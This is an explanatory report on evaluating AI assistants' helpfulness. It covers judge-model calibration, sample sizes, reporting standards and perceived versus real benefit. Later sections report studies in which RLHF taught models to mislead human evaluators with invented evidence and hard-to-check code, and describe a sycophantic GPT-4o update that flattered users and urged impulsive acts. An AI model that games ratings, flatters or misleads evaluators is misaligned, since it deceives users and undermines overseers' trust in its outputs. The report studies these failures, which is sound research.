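Suppose the company calibrates its judge on pairs from an earlier test, in which people preferred the new assistant 75% of the time, but the true rate for the present candidate is 55%. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both tests, so it picks the new assistant on 77.5% of the earlier pairs and 67.5% of the current ones. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is exactly 55%. The plain prediction-powered estimate is 75% + (67.5% − 77.5%), or 65%. The tuned estimate is the most precise of the three, but its assumption fails here and it is the furthest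 off, at about 70%, because it gives the judge less weight and so stays closer to the outdated human result.

The two papers disagree mostly about which situation evaluators are in. Chen and colleagues assume a random calibration sample, while Lee and colleagues allow the human win rate to shift but hold the judge's error rates fixed. The assumption of fixed error rates is doubtful when the pairs come from different systems. A judge that favors long answers will have a higher sensitivity for a candidate that gives long answers than for one that gives short answers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest estimating the error rates separately for, say, short and long responses. The tuned version is the better choice for a company that can draw 200 pairs at random from the ones it wants to evaluate.

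A correction can also cover more than two systems. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) uses prediction-powered inference to give each model a range of possible ranks, such as second to fourth. In its experiments with Arena votes, ranges based only on judge models were often inconsistent with human preferences. If the company adds a third assistant, such ranges would show whether the labels can distinguish between the three.

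### How many human labels a judge can save

The 2,000 judge labels made the company's 200 human labels worth 269. More judge labels would add very little. Dorner and colleagues prove that, with yes-or-no labels and random samples, no unbiased method can multiply the value of the human labels by more than

> 1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between human and judge verdicts. The company's ρ² is 0.28, so the limit is 1.39, or 279 labels. Two million more pairs would get it from 269 to 279.

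Dorner and colleagues' better-known result is that a judge no more accurate than the evaluated model can at most halve the number of human labels needed. For a win rate, "no more accurate" means that the judge agrees with people no more often than the evaluated model wins. If people prefer that model's response on 80% of pairs, a judge with 80% agreement does no better than a program that always votes for the model. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² can't exceed one half in such cases and is usually lower. In this example, the best possible judge with 80% agreement has a ρ² of 0.375, which would make 200 human labels as informative as 320 without the judge.

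That rule doesn't apply to the company's judge, because its agreement of 76.5% is well above the candidate's win rate of 55%. But the general limit of 1.39 still applies, so this judge can't save the company more than half its human labels, though a better one could in principle.

A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee any saving. Suppose people prefer the candidate on 90% of pairs, and the judge votes for it on 90% of pairs chosen at random. The two agree on 82% of pairs and produce the same win rate, but the judge's votes contain no information about the human ones, so ρ is zero. To learn that the win rates match, the company would need enough human labels to estimate the win rate without the judge.

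In practice, model labels have only modestly reduced the number of human labels needed. Dorner and colleagues calculated the most that model labels could multiply the effective number of human labels, using GPT-4 as a judge on MT-Bench and several judges on the MMLU knowledge test. The multiple stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often far below two. They also report that earlier applications of prediction-powered inference to language models rarely achieved a multiple above 1.5. Newer, stronger judges may correlate better with people. But on questions of taste, part of the gap between model and human labels comes from people disagreeing with one another, which a more capable judge can't remove.

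Lee and colleagues reached a more discouraging result with judges as recent as Claude Opus 4.6. They asked whether an evaluator with a fixed number of human labels should use them to calibrate a judge or simply average them. On Arena comparisons between Alpaca-13B and other models, none of the seven calibrated judges gave an estimate with lower variance than the human-only average, even assuming unlimited judge labels. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. Calibration did beat the human-only average on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, with the small model GPT-4.1-mini as judge.

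These comparisons used the Rogan–Gladen correction. When two systems are evenly matched, this correction improves on people alone only if the judge is right on more than 85% of the pairs that each system wins. The company's judge, at 90% and 60%, falls well short of this, but it still improves on people alone with the tuned formula. In large samples, the tuned formula can't do worse than people alone, because setting λ to zero gives the people-only estimate. The result of Lee and colleagues is therefore a good reason to avoid Rogan–Gladen when the sample is random, but it gives little reason to stop using judges.

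### Getting more out of the judge

An evaluator can raise the limit by making the judge's output more informative. Dorner and colleagues let Llama 3.1 405B give a probability instead of a yes or no. This improved the savings on MMLU for every model they evaluated, but the multiple stayed below two for models at least as strong as the judge. The company could do the same with judges that output a probability for each answer. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a few human labels to adjust the judge's scores for features such as response length. If the company tried this, it should adjust the judge with one set of human labels and correct the win rate with another, because the judge will look more accurate on the labels used to adjust it than it is on new pairs.

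The judge may also be much better on some prompts than on others. Xu and Sun note that the tuned version often gains little in practice, and argue that this is because it uses a single λ for all prompts. Suppose the company's judge agrees closely with human votes on how-to questions but tends to disagree with them on condolence letters. The two relationships could cancel out, and the best overall λ would be near zero, even though the judge is useful for half the prompts. Xu and Sun therefore use the judge only where it is informative. The estimate stays unbiased as long as the evaluator applies the same filter to the calibration set and the new pairs.

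With very few human labels, it may be worth accepting a little bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) first uses the human-labelled examples to estimate a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, then finds the result that best fits all the labels while keeping the error rates within those ranges. This prevents a few odd examples from producing implausible error rates. The average squared error was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower than with the best alternative when examples were also grouped by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when human labels were scarcest, so the company probably has less to gain with 200 labels.

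### Planning the number of labels

So far the company has taken its labels as given. Kim turns the problem round and asks how many human labels a study needs if a judge is available. The evaluator first decides how many human labels would be enough without a judge, and calls this *n\**. If the judge labels *N* pairs in total, including those that people label, and explains a share *R*² of the variance in human ratings, the number of human labels needed is

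> *n* = *n\** × (1 − *R*²) / (1 − *R*² × *n\**/*N*)

In Kim's example, *n\** is 200 and *R*² is 0.70. With 2,000 model labels, 65 human labels are enough. An evaluator who can collect 100 human labels needs only 400 model labels (for 400, the formula gives 93 human labels). The table compares this example with the company's judge, whose *R*² equals ρ².

| Pairs the judge labels | Human labels needed if *R*² = 0.70 | Human labels needed if *R*² = 0.282 |
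|---|---|---|
| 400 | 93 | 168 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 153 |
| 2,000 | 65 | 148 |
| 10,000 | 61 | 145 |
| Unlimited | 60 | 144 |

Going from 400 model labels to 2,000 saves 28 human labels in Kim's example, but going from 2,000 to 10,000 saves only four. More model labels only give a better estimate of how the judge would vote on average. When the judge explains 70% of the variance, the other 30% is unrelated to its votes, and only people can supply that information. The number of human labels needed therefore never falls below 60, which is 30% of 200. Past a few thousand pairs, the company would gain more from improving the judge than from running it on more pairs.

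An *R*² of 0.70 is also high for votes on helpfulness. If the two systems are evenly matched and the judge errs equally in both directions, the judge would have to match the human verdict on about 92% of pairs to reach it. With 80% agreement, *R*² is only 0.36. Disagreement between raters further limits *R*². The company's kappa of 0.30 means that only about 30% of the variance in single votes comes from differences between pairs. If the company collected one vote per pair, even a judge that perfectly predicted the share of raters who prefer each answer could not exceed an *R*² of 0.30. With the average of five votes, the maximum would be about 0.68.

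The company can use this to plan the larger study it needs. To halve its interval with human labels alone, people would have to rate 800 pairs. If the judge labels 10,000 pairs, people would have to rate only about 590. That saves roughly a quarter of the human work, which is worthwhile but much less than the company may have hoped for when it bought a judge that could label everything.

Kim's formula depends on an estimate of *R*² from a pilot study, and a small pilot can easily overestimate it. If the company assumed 0.70 and collected 65 human labels and 2,000 model labels, but the true figure was 0.28, its result would be only as precise as one from 89 human labels alone. Planning with a value near the bottom of the plausible range is safer.

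The evaluator can also collect more human labels on the kinds of prompt where the judge predicts human ratings poorly. Kim gives an example with 500 items of each of two kinds, where *R*² is 0.8 for the first and 0.3 for the second. To match the precision of 200 human labels alone, the design with the fewest human labels has people rate 33 items of the first kind and 61 of the second, for a total of 94, compared with about 101 if people rate the same share of both. This kind of planning saved 12.9% in Kim's most favourable case and barely more than 2% when the judge was only moderately better on one kind than on the other. The judge's performance can vary widely, though. In a study of empathic communication that Kim cites, agreement between experts and models, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects.

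### What breaks the correction

All of this relies on people rating a random sample of the pairs. The sample can unintentionally stop being random if an employee picks interesting examples, raters skip long pairs, or the company drops pairs that produced an error message. Suppose the judge favours the candidate by 12.5 points overall but by only five on short pairs, because it overrates long answers. If people rate only short pairs, the company will subtract five points and leave 7.5 points of bias in the result. The company should choose the calibration pairs with a random number generator before anyone sees the judge's verdicts, and then make sure that people rate all of them.

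The judge also has to stay the same. Many judges run on a provider's servers, and the model behind a name can change from week to week. Suppose the provider updates the judge after it has labelled the calibration set, and the new version picks the candidate on 72% of the 2,000 new pairs instead of 66%. People's preferences haven't changed, but the tuned estimate rises from 54.2% to 57.3%, the plain one from 53.5% to 59.5%, and the Rogan–Gladen one from 52% to 64%. Changing the judge's prompt can also shift the estimates. The company can avoid this by fixing the version and prompt, or by running the new judge on the calibration pairs again, which requires no new human labels.

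Each new version of the candidate model adds expense because, as Dorner and colleagues point out, an evaluator has to estimate the judge's bias separately for each model, which takes new human labels. A company that pays for human labels once and then tests every later version with the judge alone is back to replacing human raters with the judge.

Finally, the correction moves the result towards the human raters' verdicts, whether or not those verdicts are right. If the raters are much younger than the company's users, or copied some of their votes from a chatbot, more judge labels would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Lee and colleagues say they treat human verdicts as the truth, and Kim calls this a practical choice that the method can't justify.

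The same mathematics can partly solve this problem. Dorner and colleagues note that their results apply to any cheap and possibly biased rater, including crowdworkers. The company could therefore ask some of its own users to vote on a random sample of the pairs its crowdworkers judged, and use those votes to correct the crowdworkers' verdicts. This would bring the estimate closer to what users perceive, which is what the company set out to measure.

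### What a report must state

A reader who sees only "the candidate won 54.2% of comparisons" can't check any of this. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote a reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, with advice from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. It is meant for tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, but they say much of it applies to other fields, and its items on grading fit the company's test well.

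Under the standard, evaluators who use human graders should report who the graders were, how they graded and how much they agreed. Those who use a model grader should report which base model they used and how they modified it, how the automated grading worked, and whether they compared the grader with people or with other automated graders. Under a separate item, evaluators should report a measure of uncertainty and the number of evaluation runs.

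These items treat human and model grading as separate cases, so a combined estimate needs some additions. An agreement rate of 76.5% would satisfy the item on comparison with people, but the report should give sensitivity and specificity instead, along with the size of each sample, how the evaluator chose the calibration pairs, and which formula produced the result. It should also give the results from people alone and from the judge alone, so that readers can see how much work the correction did. The company's version could read:

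> We recruited 50 crowdworkers to match the ages of our users. They compared our candidate and current assistants on 200 prompts drawn at random from user requests. Five people voted on each pair of answers without knowing which assistant wrote which, and ties were not allowed. Two raters agreed on 65% of pairs (kappa 0.30, before any exclusions). The majority preferred the candidate on 55.0% of pairs. A judge model (name, version, dates and full prompt in the appendix) compared the same 200 pairs and 2,000 others from the same source. We showed it each pair in both orders and chose one verdict at random when the two conflicted. It matched the human majority on 90% of the pairs that the candidate won and 60% of those that the candidate lost. On the 2,000 other pairs, it preferred the candidate 66.0% of the time. Using tuned prediction-powered inference (λ = 0.51), we estimate the candidate's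 win rate at 54.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.3% to 60.2%. Because the interval includes 50%, this does not establish that people find the candidate more helpful.

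## When a response seems helpful but does not help

All the corrections so far help the company estimate more accurately how often people find the candidate more helpful. But even if a larger study put that share at 60% of comparisons, with a narrow interval, the company wouldn't know whether its users would solve more problems or make better decisions after switching. It would have to measure that benefit separately, and few researchers have measured both the benefit and how helpful people found the AI.

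### Why perception and benefit come apart

Readers can't see some flaws in a response unless they already know the subject. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) tested how 18 models respond to people who want advice. In one invented prompt, a 62-year-old wants to become an airline pilot. GPT-4o-mini welcomed the idea and listed ten steps, but didn't mention that US airline pilots must retire at 65. The plan looks thorough to a reader who doesn't know this rule.

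People also like to hear that they are right. Ariel and Laban cite work by Sharma and colleagues that traced models' habit of flattering users to human judgments that reward agreement. This fits the earlier finding of lower satisfaction with an objective persona in discussions of opinions. But a flattering response can still be useful. Ariel and Laban had two people score 80 responses to problems with a hidden obstacle. Of the 28 responses that flattered the user, 25 also gave real help. Three responses that did not flatter the user gave too little help. A preference for flattery therefore misleads raters only when the more flattering response is less useful.

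When readers can't judge the substance of a response, they may rely on signs that usually go with quality, such as length, a confident tone or citations. That may be why Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with dead web links. In a medical study described below, one participant justified a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The company's raters also vote before anyone has tried the advice by washing the shoes or sitting the civics test. Even afterwards, users know only what happened when they followed the advice, not what would have happened with different advice or none, so they can easily credit the assistant with a result they would have got anyway.

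### Developers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that compared perceived and measured benefit. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers to complete 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers allowed AI tools on a random selection of the tasks. Beforehand, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

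The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown is 2% to 39%, so the true effect may have been small. Even at 2%, the developers' estimate, which had barely changed after they used the tools, would be 22 points too favourable.

Becker's trial doesn't show that AI slows programmers in general. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 96 Google engineers did a complex task. AI cut their time by about 21%, though with a wide confidence interval, so an engineer who reported a 20% saving would have been about right. Becker's developers worked on mature projects that they already knew well, with tools from early 2025. They may also have found the work less tiring with AI and assumed that it was faster. Less tiring work would be a real benefit, even though the developers were wrong about the time.

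METR then tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools. In a February update, METR (2026) reported on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| Trial | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

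METR considers the later figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. More developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. These refusals are some evidence that the tools had improved, because developers gave up paid work to keep using them. But the developers had also believed the tools helped in early 2025, when the trial found a slowdown.

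The answers also depend on which benefit the question mentions. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI. The median respondent said AI made their tasks three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because people take on less valuable tasks when AI makes them quick. For example, a researcher may spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but adds little to the project.

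Even the answers about value may have been too high. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two questions. It could see public work from two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they were better calibrated or because they overreacted to the trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and the survey measured no outcomes, so it can't show how large the overstatement was.

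### Medical advice that got lost on the way

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) tested how well people could use a chatbot's medical advice. The researchers asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in one or two of ten scenarios. Participants chose a next step on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Doctors had set the correct answers. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's.

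When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right next step 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right next step less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing the next step, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

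In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out important details. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, but people often left it out of their answers. Only 34% of the conditions that the models suggested were correct, compared with 39% of those that people finally listed. Two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

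Afterwards, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes, even though their own results did not justify it. However, users of the other two models were no more likely than the control group to recommend chatbots, and participants across the study tended to be more confident when they had chosen the right next step, so their perceptions had some value. Willingness to recommend chatbots is also a broader judgment than a rating of one response. GPT-4o's users may have valued its clear explanations or the time it saved them.

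The study used models from 2024 and imaginary symptoms, so it doesn't show how well people with real symptoms would do with a current model. But it does expose a weakness in the company's design, because raters who compare two finished answers never have to decide what to tell the assistant or which of its suggestions to act on. An assistant that asks a good question first might help users more even if it looks less helpful to these raters.

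### Emotional support that people rate alike

When an outcome would take months to appear or researchers can't ethically test it, they can check whether ordinary raters notice something that specialists consider important. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) did this for emotional support in *What Users Cannot See*. They had GPT-5.6 respond three times to each of 2,991 Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist.

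Two judge models scored the responses for soothing, reframing and endorsing. Soothing means comforting the user, reframing means offering another way to see the situation, and endorsing mostly means agreeing with the user about what happened or who is to blame. If someone writes that a colleague ignored them in a meeting out of spite, "That must have hurt" soothes, "Could he have been distracted?" reframes, and "He was being cruel" endorses. Both the friend and the therapist soothed more than the default. The friend also endorsed more and reframed less than the default, while the therapist did the opposite. Chi and colleagues worry that endorsement can reinforce a distressing interpretation that may be wrong.

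Each of 94 American adults then saw one post with all three responses in random order. Participants rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4 and marked which behaviours it contained.

| Response style | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Default | 2.73 |
| Friend | 2.87 |
| Therapist | 2.78 |

The difference between friend and therapist was well within the half-point margin that the researchers had chosen in advance to count as equivalent. Participants also often missed endorsement. When two clinically trained annotators agreed that a response contained a particular form of endorsement, a majority of lay raters spotted it in only 18 of 30 cases (60%). When both annotators agreed that it was absent, a majority of lay raters agreed in 86% of cases.

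The equal ratings are weaker evidence of a blind spot than they appear. In the full set, the friend accepted the user's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often than the therapist did. If the gap was similar in the 90 responses that people rated, and raters had taken off one point whenever a response accepted the explanation, the friend's average would have dropped by only 0.13 points relative to the therapist's. A slight preference for the friendlier tone could hide that difference. The 60% figure is more direct evidence, but it rests on 30 cases, and its confidence interval runs from 42% to 75%.

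The specialists' standard was also uncertain, since the two annotators had a kappa of only 0.40 on endorsement, compared with 0.80 on soothing. Chi and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone felt better or worse later. Endorsement can be appropriate, for instance when someone has been treated unfairly. The study therefore shows that helpfulness ratings are a poor measure of how much endorsement a response contains, but it doesn't show that people were wrong to rate the responses alike.

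### Comfort in place of an answer

Ariel and Laban had a more definite standard, because most of their prompts asked for practical help. They wrote 230 scenarios about matters such as health, money and work, and scored 4,134 responses without knowing which model had written them. In one example, someone has just lost their job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. A good response might acknowledge the fear, then advise the person to apply for unemployment benefit that day and work out their monthly spending. Ariel and Laban call it goal displacement when a response instead tells the person to take time to process the news and lean on friends, and leaves out the practical steps.

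Raters scored each response from 0 to 3 on how far it advanced the user's goal. They also applied a deletion test, mentally removing every sentence that only offered support and checking whether a useful answer remained. In 130 of the scenarios, a fact ruled out the obvious answer, and in half of those the person was also distressed. Failure rates on the 130 scenarios ranged from 0% for five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to 37.7% for Llama 3 8B.

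Two people recruited through Prolific scored 191 of the responses by the same definitions and rated how helpful each response seemed on a scale from 0 to 3. These helpfulness ratings had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the authors' goal scores.

Ariel and Laban see this as evidence that their goal scores measure something ordinary readers care about. That is fair, but the correlation is too low for perceived helpfulness and the goal score to replace each other. If both followed a bell curve, the response that seemed more helpful would also have the higher goal score in about 64% of randomly chosen pairs. Perceived helpfulness would then predict the goal score about as well as one of the company's raters predicts another.

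Part of the gap is probably noise. If half the variation in single helpfulness ratings were random, even a perfect measure of the goal could correlate with them at only about 0.71, and the observed 0.42 would imply an underlying correlation of about 0.59. Averaging many people's ratings would then raise their correlation with the goal scores. Other features of the study may have made 0.42 too high. The two raters had studied definitions and worked examples of goal displacement, which most users will never do. The sample also contained more failures than usual (about 23% of the practical-obstacle responses, compared with 9% in the full set), and a wider spread of quality usually raises a correlation.

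The same two people's goal scores closely matched the authors' (weighted kappa 0.89), so they could tell whether a response advanced the goal, but they considered other things when rating its helpfulness. Their answers to a more pointed yes-or-no question, "Did the chatbot prioritise being nice over being useful?", came closer to the formal scores, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.62 with displacement.

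The figure of 0.42 gives some support for comparing systems by their average ratings, as long as the raters' mistakes don't favour one system over the other. It gives much less support when the systems differ in warmth. Suppose the company's candidate offers comfort instead of an answer on 20 of the 200 prompts, and wins 60% of the votes on them. If raters had recognised these responses as failures and voted against all of them, its overall win rate would have been 48% instead of 54%.

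### When ratings and outcomes agree

Among 15 of the models that Ariel and Laban tested, those with higher Arena ratings tended to fail less often (rank correlation −0.71). Voters may have noticed the failures and voted against them, or more capable models may do better on both measures. GPT-4o was an exception. It was among Arena's strongest models but failed on 17% of the practical-obstacle prompts, and on 31% of those without distress.

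*Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) provides better evidence of agreement. In the study, 114 people monitored four simulated drones with the help of spoken alerts. One assistant described every problem in full, in order, and often ran out of time. The other shortened its alerts about problems that the listener had been briefed on ("battery low" instead of "drone 3, battery low") and used the time saved for unexpected ones. Each participant worked with one assistant for 20 short scenes and said after each scene whether the assistant had helped.

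| Assistant | Problems caught | Scenes in which people found it helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Full alerts | 78.5% | 83.8% |
| Alerts adapted to the listener | 85.8% | 92.9% |

Participants received no scores or feedback, but they could tell when an assistant had pointed out something they hadn't noticed. Ratings of the full-alert assistant fell over the session while ratings of the other assistant stayed steady, so a single early rating would have understated the difference.

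However, the better-rated assistant didn't leave people with a significantly more accurate picture of the scene afterwards. Its ratings matched how well people did during the task but would have been a poor guide to what people remembered. That difference should matter to a company that sells a tutoring assistant.

These participants used the help immediately and could notice some of its failures, whereas METR's developers had to compare their actual time with a guess at how long the work would have taken without AI. That may explain why perception was accurate in the first study and badly wrong in METR's, though the tasks also differed in many other ways.

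### What users know better than experts

When experts and users disagree, the users may be right about what they needed. In 35 scenarios, Ariel and Laban decided that the person wanted only emotional support, and they counted unrequested problem-solving as a failure. One invented user had lost about $40,000 in cryptocurrency. A real person in that position might want sympathy, or might be glad to learn whether the loss reduces their tax bill. Only that person can say which response is better, so the researchers can't check their judgment with invented users.

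Expert scores also depend on the expert's training. During calibration, the two authors disagreed about a response that gave a diabetic user a training plan without considering the diabetes. The author with a clinical background scored it 0 out of 3 on advancing the user's goal, because following the plan could be harmful. The other author, a behavioural scientist, gave it 2 because it contained steps the user could take. They then agreed to give at most 1 to any response that ignored such an obstacle. The rule is sensible, but their later agreement partly reflects this decision about what should count as help.

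Feeling helped can also be valuable in itself. Someone who is grieving may mostly want to feel understood. At work, a tool that saves no time may still make a tedious job bearable. One developer told METR that working without AI was like crossing the city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. In the later survey, the median participant said they would give up 29% of their salary for a month to keep their AI tools. METR calls this weak evidence, partly because a model had estimated the salaries, but it suggests that people value something about the tools besides saving time.

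A low expert score doesn't necessarily mean that a high user rating is wrong. The expert's score is the better guide to benefit when the expert knows a relevant fact that the user doesn't, such as the pilots' retirement age, but the user's rating is better when the disagreement is about what the user wanted. It may take a later outcome to show who was right on questions such as whether to challenge an angry person's version of events.

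### Which remedy closes which gap

The company has four ways to learn more about actual benefit, and each deals with a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | Gap it closes | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Expert raters | Errors that ordinary readers can't recognise | What this user wanted, and what happens later |
| Time to verify | Errors that a rater can look up | Flattery, and errors that nobody thinks to check |
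| Ratings after use | Failures that the user notices in practice | What would have happened without the advice |
| Outcome measures | The difference between feeling helped and getting a better result | Benefits that nobody measured |

When a prompt doesn't justify the cost of an expert, asking non-specialists a precise question may be a cheaper substitute. Ariel and Laban gave non-specialist raters written definitions, four worked examples and a comprehension check, and the raters' goal scores closely matched their own. The company could ask a separate group, "Would this person be able to do what they asked about?", and should keep those answers apart from the helpfulness votes.

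Judge models can also rate some of these behaviours. On endorsement, the two judges in Chi and colleagues' study had kappas of 0.63 and 0.65 with the average of the two annotators, compared with 0.41 for the average lay rater. Agreement was lower on the severity of goal displacement, where the judges in Ariel and Laban's study had a kappa of only 0.49 with the two Prolific raters. A judge could flag responses for a person to inspect, but the company should first test it on the behaviour it is meant to find.

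Giving raters time to verify a response helps only if they think of the right thing to check. Someone who reads the pilot's ten steps may never think to look up a retirement age. In Bean and colleagues' study, the control group mostly relied on searches and trusted websites and named more relevant conditions than the chatbot users. That suggests checking an assistant's medical advice against such sources could help, although the study didn't test this. As noted earlier, the company's main raters shouldn't do this checking.

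Ratings after use are easy to collect. A week after someone asks about gym shoes, the company could ask whether they tried the advice and whether the smell is gone. This would catch advice that obviously failed, but it wouldn't have corrected METR's developers, who still believed after finishing the work that they had saved time. The people who reply may also be unrepresentative, because those whose advice failed may have stopped using the assistant. So the company should compare what share of each assistant's users reply, as well as what they say.

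Outcome measures need a comparison group. The company could randomly give some users the candidate assistant and others the current one, then record a result that matters, such as whether they complete a tax form correctly. This design would avoid much of METR's recruitment problem, because nobody would have to work without AI. But the difference between the two assistants may be small. People in Bean and colleagues' study chose the right next step about 43% of the time. If users get the right result at that rate, the company would need roughly 1,550 independent results per assistant for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point improvement.

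Simulated users would be a cheaper but unreliable substitute for real ones. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their success on a scenario didn't predict how well real people did on it. The company can use simulated users to find faults before a trial, but it needs real users to measure the benefit.

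## What happens when systems are selected or trained on ratings

So far the company has compared two finished assistants without tuning either to win the test. If raters slightly overrate confident answers but both assistants are equally confident, the win rate is still a fair guide to which is more useful. But a developer who tries many versions and keeps the highest-rated one will tend to keep a confident one, and a developer who trains on the ratings will push the model towards confidence as long as raters reward it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

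### Picking the best of many variants

Even without such bias, choosing a winner inflates its score. Suppose the company's engineers make several variants of the candidate, all exactly as helpful as the current assistant, so each has a true win rate of 50%. They test each variant on its own 200 prompts with five raters per prompt, which gives each score a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, as before. Then they keep the variant with the highest score.

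| Variants tested | Average score of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 51.3% |
| 5 | 52.7% |
| 10 | 53.5% |
| 50 | 55.2% |

With ten variants, there is a 22% chance that at least one has a 95% confidence interval entirely above 50%. If the company's 54% came from the best of ten such variants, luck could explain nearly all of its lead.

Real variants differ, so selection usually finds something better than average. If their true win rates average 50% with a standard deviation of two points, the highest-scoring of ten variants will score 54.7% on average, but its true win rate will average 52%. Its average apparent lead is therefore more than double its average true lead. The company can remove this exaggeration by testing the winner again on new prompts, and it should report how many variants it tried.

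Collecting new votes can't correct for raters' consistent preference for qualities other than helpfulness. Suppose the variants differ as much in how readily they agree with the user as in how useful they are, and raters reward both qualities equally. About half of the winner's real lead will then come from agreeableness, and new raters will reward that agreeableness too.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

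Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) optimizes for ratings more strongly than picking among finished variants does. A developer typically trains the language model to produce answers that a reward model scores higher. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects people's ability to spot mistakes.

The researchers used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a small model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the other, a different small model wrote a program to solve a problem. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other on Arena votes. For the programming task, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest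 tests for each problem. They chose this method because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and gave them three minutes per answer. They also hired ten students who could program and gave them ten minutes per answer.

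| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in points | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more correct after training. In the first row, people were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

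The trained reading model's invented evidence was more persuasive, and its arguments for wrong answers were consistent. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so the students relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

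When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the original reward had caused the problem. Yet for programs, that reward correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as the students' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). A judge model that agreed with people this closely might well pass the company's tests as a substitute for a human rater, but its ratings would still be a poor reward for training.

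The reading result partly reflects the time limit. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which take roughly 15 minutes to read, so people with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The models were also small, and the researchers didn't test how much more time or expertise would have helped. But many users spend less than three minutes reading an answer, and they often ask because they don't have time to read the source.

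### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Seven months later, the same kind of problem appeared in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

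OpenAI had trained the update with several reward signals, including a new one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong. But users can also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Other changes, including one to how the model used its memory of past conversations, may have contributed. This explanation was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs data.

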